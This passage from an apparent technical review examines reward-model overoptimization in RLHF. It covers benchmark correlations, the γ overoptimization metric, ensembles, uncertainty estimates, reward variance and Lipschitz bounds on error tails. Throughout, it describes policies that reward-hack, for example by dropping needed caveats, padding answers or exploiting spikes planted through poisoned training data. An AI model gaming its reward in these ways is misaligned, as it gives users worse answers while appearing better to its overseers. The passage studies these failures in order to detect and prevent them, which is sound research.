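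When a reward model makes this sort of error, the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized for the resulting mistake, so any small bias in the reward can decide which behavior it learns. If leaving out a necessary caveat raises the score by 0.1 because the answer sounds more confident, and the reward model doesn't penalize the omission, the policy will learn to leave the caveat out.

Liu and colleagues' own benchmark comes close to testing this. Its 1,203 pairs of responses are mostly about law, policy and compliance. In each pair, the worse response keeps the length, structure and tone of the better one but contains one deliberate flaw. The eight reward models chose the better response 87% to 100% of the time on one type of flawed legal reasoning, but only 46% to 79% of the time on another. When the flaw was a missing caveat, they chose the better response 21% to 77% of the time.

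The 21% doesn't show excessive invariance, however. A model insensitive to the missing caveats would choose more or less at random and score about 50%. This one clearly favored the answers without caveats, a pattern much like the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. Scores near 50% are more likely to reflect excessive invariance, but Liu and colleagues report only which response scored higher. The size of the difference would show whether a model was insensitive to the flaw or responded to it inconsistently.

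Remedies for oversensitivity can also make a reward model miss differences that matter. Clustering reduced the discriminative ability of one reward model, GRM, from 97.0% to 82.6%, which means it often grouped good answers with bad ones or scored them almost equally. The paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on the original chat prompts with subtle differences, perhaps because some of those differences looked like rewording. A developer who tests harmless edits should therefore also test edits that ought to matter, such as a changed dose or a deleted "not", and check that these change the score much more than the harmless ones do.

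## Does smoothness add anything to other warning signs?

Even a well-designed smoothness test is worth running only if it predicts overoptimization better than the checks developers already have. No published study seems to have tested this, but studies of several existing checks suggest how much smoothness could still explain. Some of these checks also rely on the assumption of smoothness.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

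The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this accuracy predicts real users' opinions. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on the preferences of a different reward model. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models' answers, then cast 12,190 votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' scores on a new benchmark with their results in best-of-16 sampling and PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge answers for individual users.

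The table gives the correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the resulting policies. The last row uses rank correlations.

| Study | Reward models | Best-of-$n$ | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | not tested | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-$n$, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | probably 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

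The 0.72 is the correlation across the 17 pairs of scores that Malik and colleagues list. It is misleading because three of the 17 reward models were deliberately bad, and among the other 14 the correlation is about −0.72.

Benchmark scores were a poor guide to PPO results, mainly because some reward models came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it raised the policy's average score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model built from the policy's own starting model scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet it raised the policy to 60.2. Other benchmarks had the same problem. The policy scores come from each policy's best checkpoint, so they don't show how far the policies declined afterwards.

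The 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, so the best one will look better than it is. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with users' votes. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better (a correlation of 0.80) than average accuracy did. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. They also warn that DPO may involve less overoptimization than PPO.

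Both correlations for *Personalized RewardBench* are odd multiples of 1/35, as rank correlations among six items always are. With six reward models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy seems to predict even less when a policy has no separate reward model. Among models of the same size, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the reward implied by a policy and the policy's win rate.

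Better test data helps somewhat. When Wen and colleagues used five responses per prompt instead of two, the best rank correlations rose from about 0.64 to 0.68 or 0.69. For PPO, the most useful comparisons were between excellent and middling responses, presumably because PPO pushes the policy towards responses that score very well. Calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, was almost useless, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-$n$ and 0.06 for PPO.

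### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that predicts overoptimization itself. They tested 14 reward models on mathematics, where correct answers provide a true reward. For each one, they plotted the proxy reward $g$ and the true reward $f$ of the best of up to 1,024 responses against $x$, the square root of the KL divergence. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves relative to the area under the true one:

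$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

$\gamma$ measures the gap between the curves, so despite its name it can be large even if the true reward never falls. It correlated strongly with the results of best-of-64 sampling, but that correlation is partly automatic, since better answers also increase the area in the denominator. The correlation with PPO results is more informative, with $\gamma$ explaining over 70% of the variation between reward models.

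Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 responses per reward model, so the researchers tried to predict it with 16 smaller tests. The test that RewardBench uses for mathematics explained only 3% of the variation in $\gamma$ for one of their two policies. It compares short human solutions with wordy wrong answers from GPT-4, so a reward model can do well by favoring short answers. The best test took three correct and three incorrect answers from various language models and checked whether every correct answer scored higher than every incorrect one. It explained 94% of the variation for one policy and 84% for the other.

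These figures leave little for smoothness to explain, at least in mathematics. But they are probably too high, because they come from the best of 16 tests on only 14 reward models. There may also be more left to explain outside mathematics. On a safety task with nine reward models, the recommended design had a rank correlation of just over 0.6 with best-of-16 results.

The test that best predicted $\gamma$ wasn't the best predictor of PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark, but not as the only target when designing one. The same caution would apply to a smoothness measure chosen because it correlates with $\gamma$.

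### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last method is uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), one of the defences that Ono and colleagues tested.

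Suppose a response with an odd suffix deserves a score of 1, and the five models give it 6, 1, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The average is 2.0, so the policy still gains from the suffix. The lowest score is 0.9, and UWO gives 0.07 if it subtracts half the variance from the average. Now suppose a padded answer also deserves 1, but the models give it 5.8, 6.1, 6.0, 5.9 and 6.2. The lowest score is 5.8 and UWO gives 5.99, so neither method detects the error.

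In Coste and colleagues' experiments, both cautious methods prevented overoptimization even when choosing the best of 12,500 responses. With a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, their final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Under PPO, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse. In Ono and colleagues' summarization tests, however, UWO did worse than ordinary GRPO.

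The reward models in such an ensemble differ only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They share a pretrained model and every flaw in the training comparisons. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were also pretrained separately. But even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes.

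Ensembles and smoothness tests therefore overlap a good deal. Both can detect a spike that appears in one reward model by accident, and both miss a gradual preference for length that every reward model learns. Smoothness has an advantage when the ensemble members share a spike. If the training data is poisoned, as in the "SUDO" example, all five models may learn the same spike and their scores may agree, but a tight enough Lipschitz bound would rule that spike out.

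Smoothing the ensemble members could also hide useful disagreement. If two reward models agree on a training response and both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, their scores for a response at distance $d$ can differ by at most $2Ld$. At a distance of 0.5, this limit is 10 points for $L = 10$ and 0.2 points for $L = 0.2$. The smoother models would still nearly agree even if the true reward had changed by 5 points.

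### Distance from familiar responses

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Their estimate, which the AdvPO method uses, depends on how well the training data cover a response's final-layer features $h$:

$$U(h) = b\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

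The sum runs over all the training responses, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the confidence level. Suppose there are two features, and $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal because the first feature was much more common in training. Then a response with features $(1,0)$ has uncertainty $0.1b$, and one with $(0,1)$ has uncertainty $b$.

This takes much less compute than an ensemble. Like the Bayesian version of Ono and colleagues' radius, it hardly changes when a developer rescales the features, but it requires the training data.

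Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most $U$ plus a constant. Their result assumes an infinitely wide network and a true reward that is nearly a linear function of the features. Linear functions change gradually, so this means assuming that the true reward is smooth in the feature space. That is doubtful when a valid proof and an invalid one have almost the same features.

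They report that uncertainty tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards during PPO. Like the evidence on policy flatness, this result comes from following a policy through training, so it doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate can identify the better of two reward models.

Yuchun Miao and colleagues proposed a related warning sign in 2024. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes each response through an information bottleneck, a noisy layer trained to keep what predicts the annotators' choices and discard the rest. Responses from overoptimized policies tended to be outliers in this layer. To detect them, the researchers group the optimized policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the original policy, and add up the distances, weighted by cluster size. A policy that has really improved may also produce unfamiliar responses,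 so a high total doesn't prove reward hacking.

Both methods treat distance from familiar responses as a sign of possible error. This makes sense only if the error changes gradually, as the nearest-point bound assumes.

Knowing the error's Lipschitz constant, $L_e$, could make these methods more informative, because $L_e$ limits how quickly the error can grow with distance. But a smoothness test measures only the slope of the reward, not of the error.

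### When a flatter reward is a worse teacher

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in score between two such responses:

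$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

When all the likely responses get nearly the same score, the policy gradient is tiny. The researchers prove that the gradient doesn't grow quickly during training when the reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the proxy is.

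To test this, they took a gold reward and compressed the differences between responses without changing their order. This kept its accuracy at 100% but gave it a variance of 0.11. They also trained five ordinary reward models, whose variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63 and whose accuracy on the policy's responses ranged from 59% to 66%. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the differences in variance didn't just reflect different units. The perfectly accurate reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones.

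Across these six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass over the data. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain, largely because the set included the compressed reward. A simple average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

Smoothing can cause the same problem. If the reward's Lipschitz constant is $L$, the reward variance is at most $\tfrac12 L^2$ times the average squared distance between the policy's responses. With $L = 0.2$ and responses that are all 1 unit apart, the variance can't exceed 0.02. A low gradient norm, which Ackermann and colleagues associate with an accurate reward, can therefore also mean that the reward model gives the policy's responses nearly the same reward.

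High variance isn't a sign of trustworthiness either. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, and the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward didn't rise to match. With longer training, policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner than the policy trained on the gold reward, and some could get worse. Variance mostly predicts how fast a policy learns, so a developer still has to check whether the policy is learning the right thing. Variance also depends on the policy, so the same reward model may work well for training one language model and badly for another.

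### Does a Lipschitz bound control the tail of the error?

Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty may fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are light-tailed when the chance of an extreme error shrinks at least exponentially with its size. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward as high as desired. A developer would therefore want to know whether smoothing the reward model makes the tail lighter.

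It can, but only under certain conditions. Let $x_0$ be a typical response and $D$ the distance from it to a random response from the original policy. The error at the random response exceeds the error at $x_0$ by at most $L_e D$, so

$$P\big(e(x) - e(x_0) > t\big) \le P\big(D > t/L_e\big)$$

If large distances are exponentially rare, so are large errors. Suppose $D$ has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. When $L_e = 4$, the probability of an excess error of 40 points or more is at most about 1 in 22,000. Halving $L_e$ to 2 lowers that bound to about 1 in 485 million.

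If the distances are heavy-tailed, the errors can be too. Suppose the chance that $D$ exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$ for $t$ above 1. The bound on the chance of the same error is then 1 in 100 when $L_e = 4$ and 1 in 400 when $L_e = 2$. Reducing $L_e$ shrinks the errors but doesn't change the type of tail. For example, the smooth reward model from earlier that adds 0.01 points per word would have heavy-tailed errors if response lengths were heavy-tailed.

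A reward model can also have light tails without being smooth. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. Clipping the scores bounds them, even if they still jump between the two limits. Any reward model with a maximum input length technically has bounded scores, so the researchers ask whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution within their range.

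A developer can roughly check whether a reward model's errors are light-tailed by sampling its scores, without any labels, because light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama model. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, because 16,000 samples would almost certainly miss a response that appears one time in a billion.

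Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a reward model safe. The hopeful result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. If padding an answer raises its score but makes it worse, the error rises as the true reward falls. Optimization can then lower the true reward even if extreme errors are very rare.

### How to test whether smoothness adds anything

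A fair test would predict overoptimization from the accuracy and reward variance of many reward models, then check whether adding a smoothness measure improves the predictions. Most of the studies above are too small for this. With nine reward models, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it were about 0.8 or higher. They would need about 85 models to have a good chance of detecting one of 0.3.

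Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models would be a good starting point because they already have benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. Measuring how much harmless edits change each model's scores would require no further training. Best-of-16 sampling is too mild to cause much overoptimization, but choosing the best of 1,000 responses would need only more sampling and scoring.
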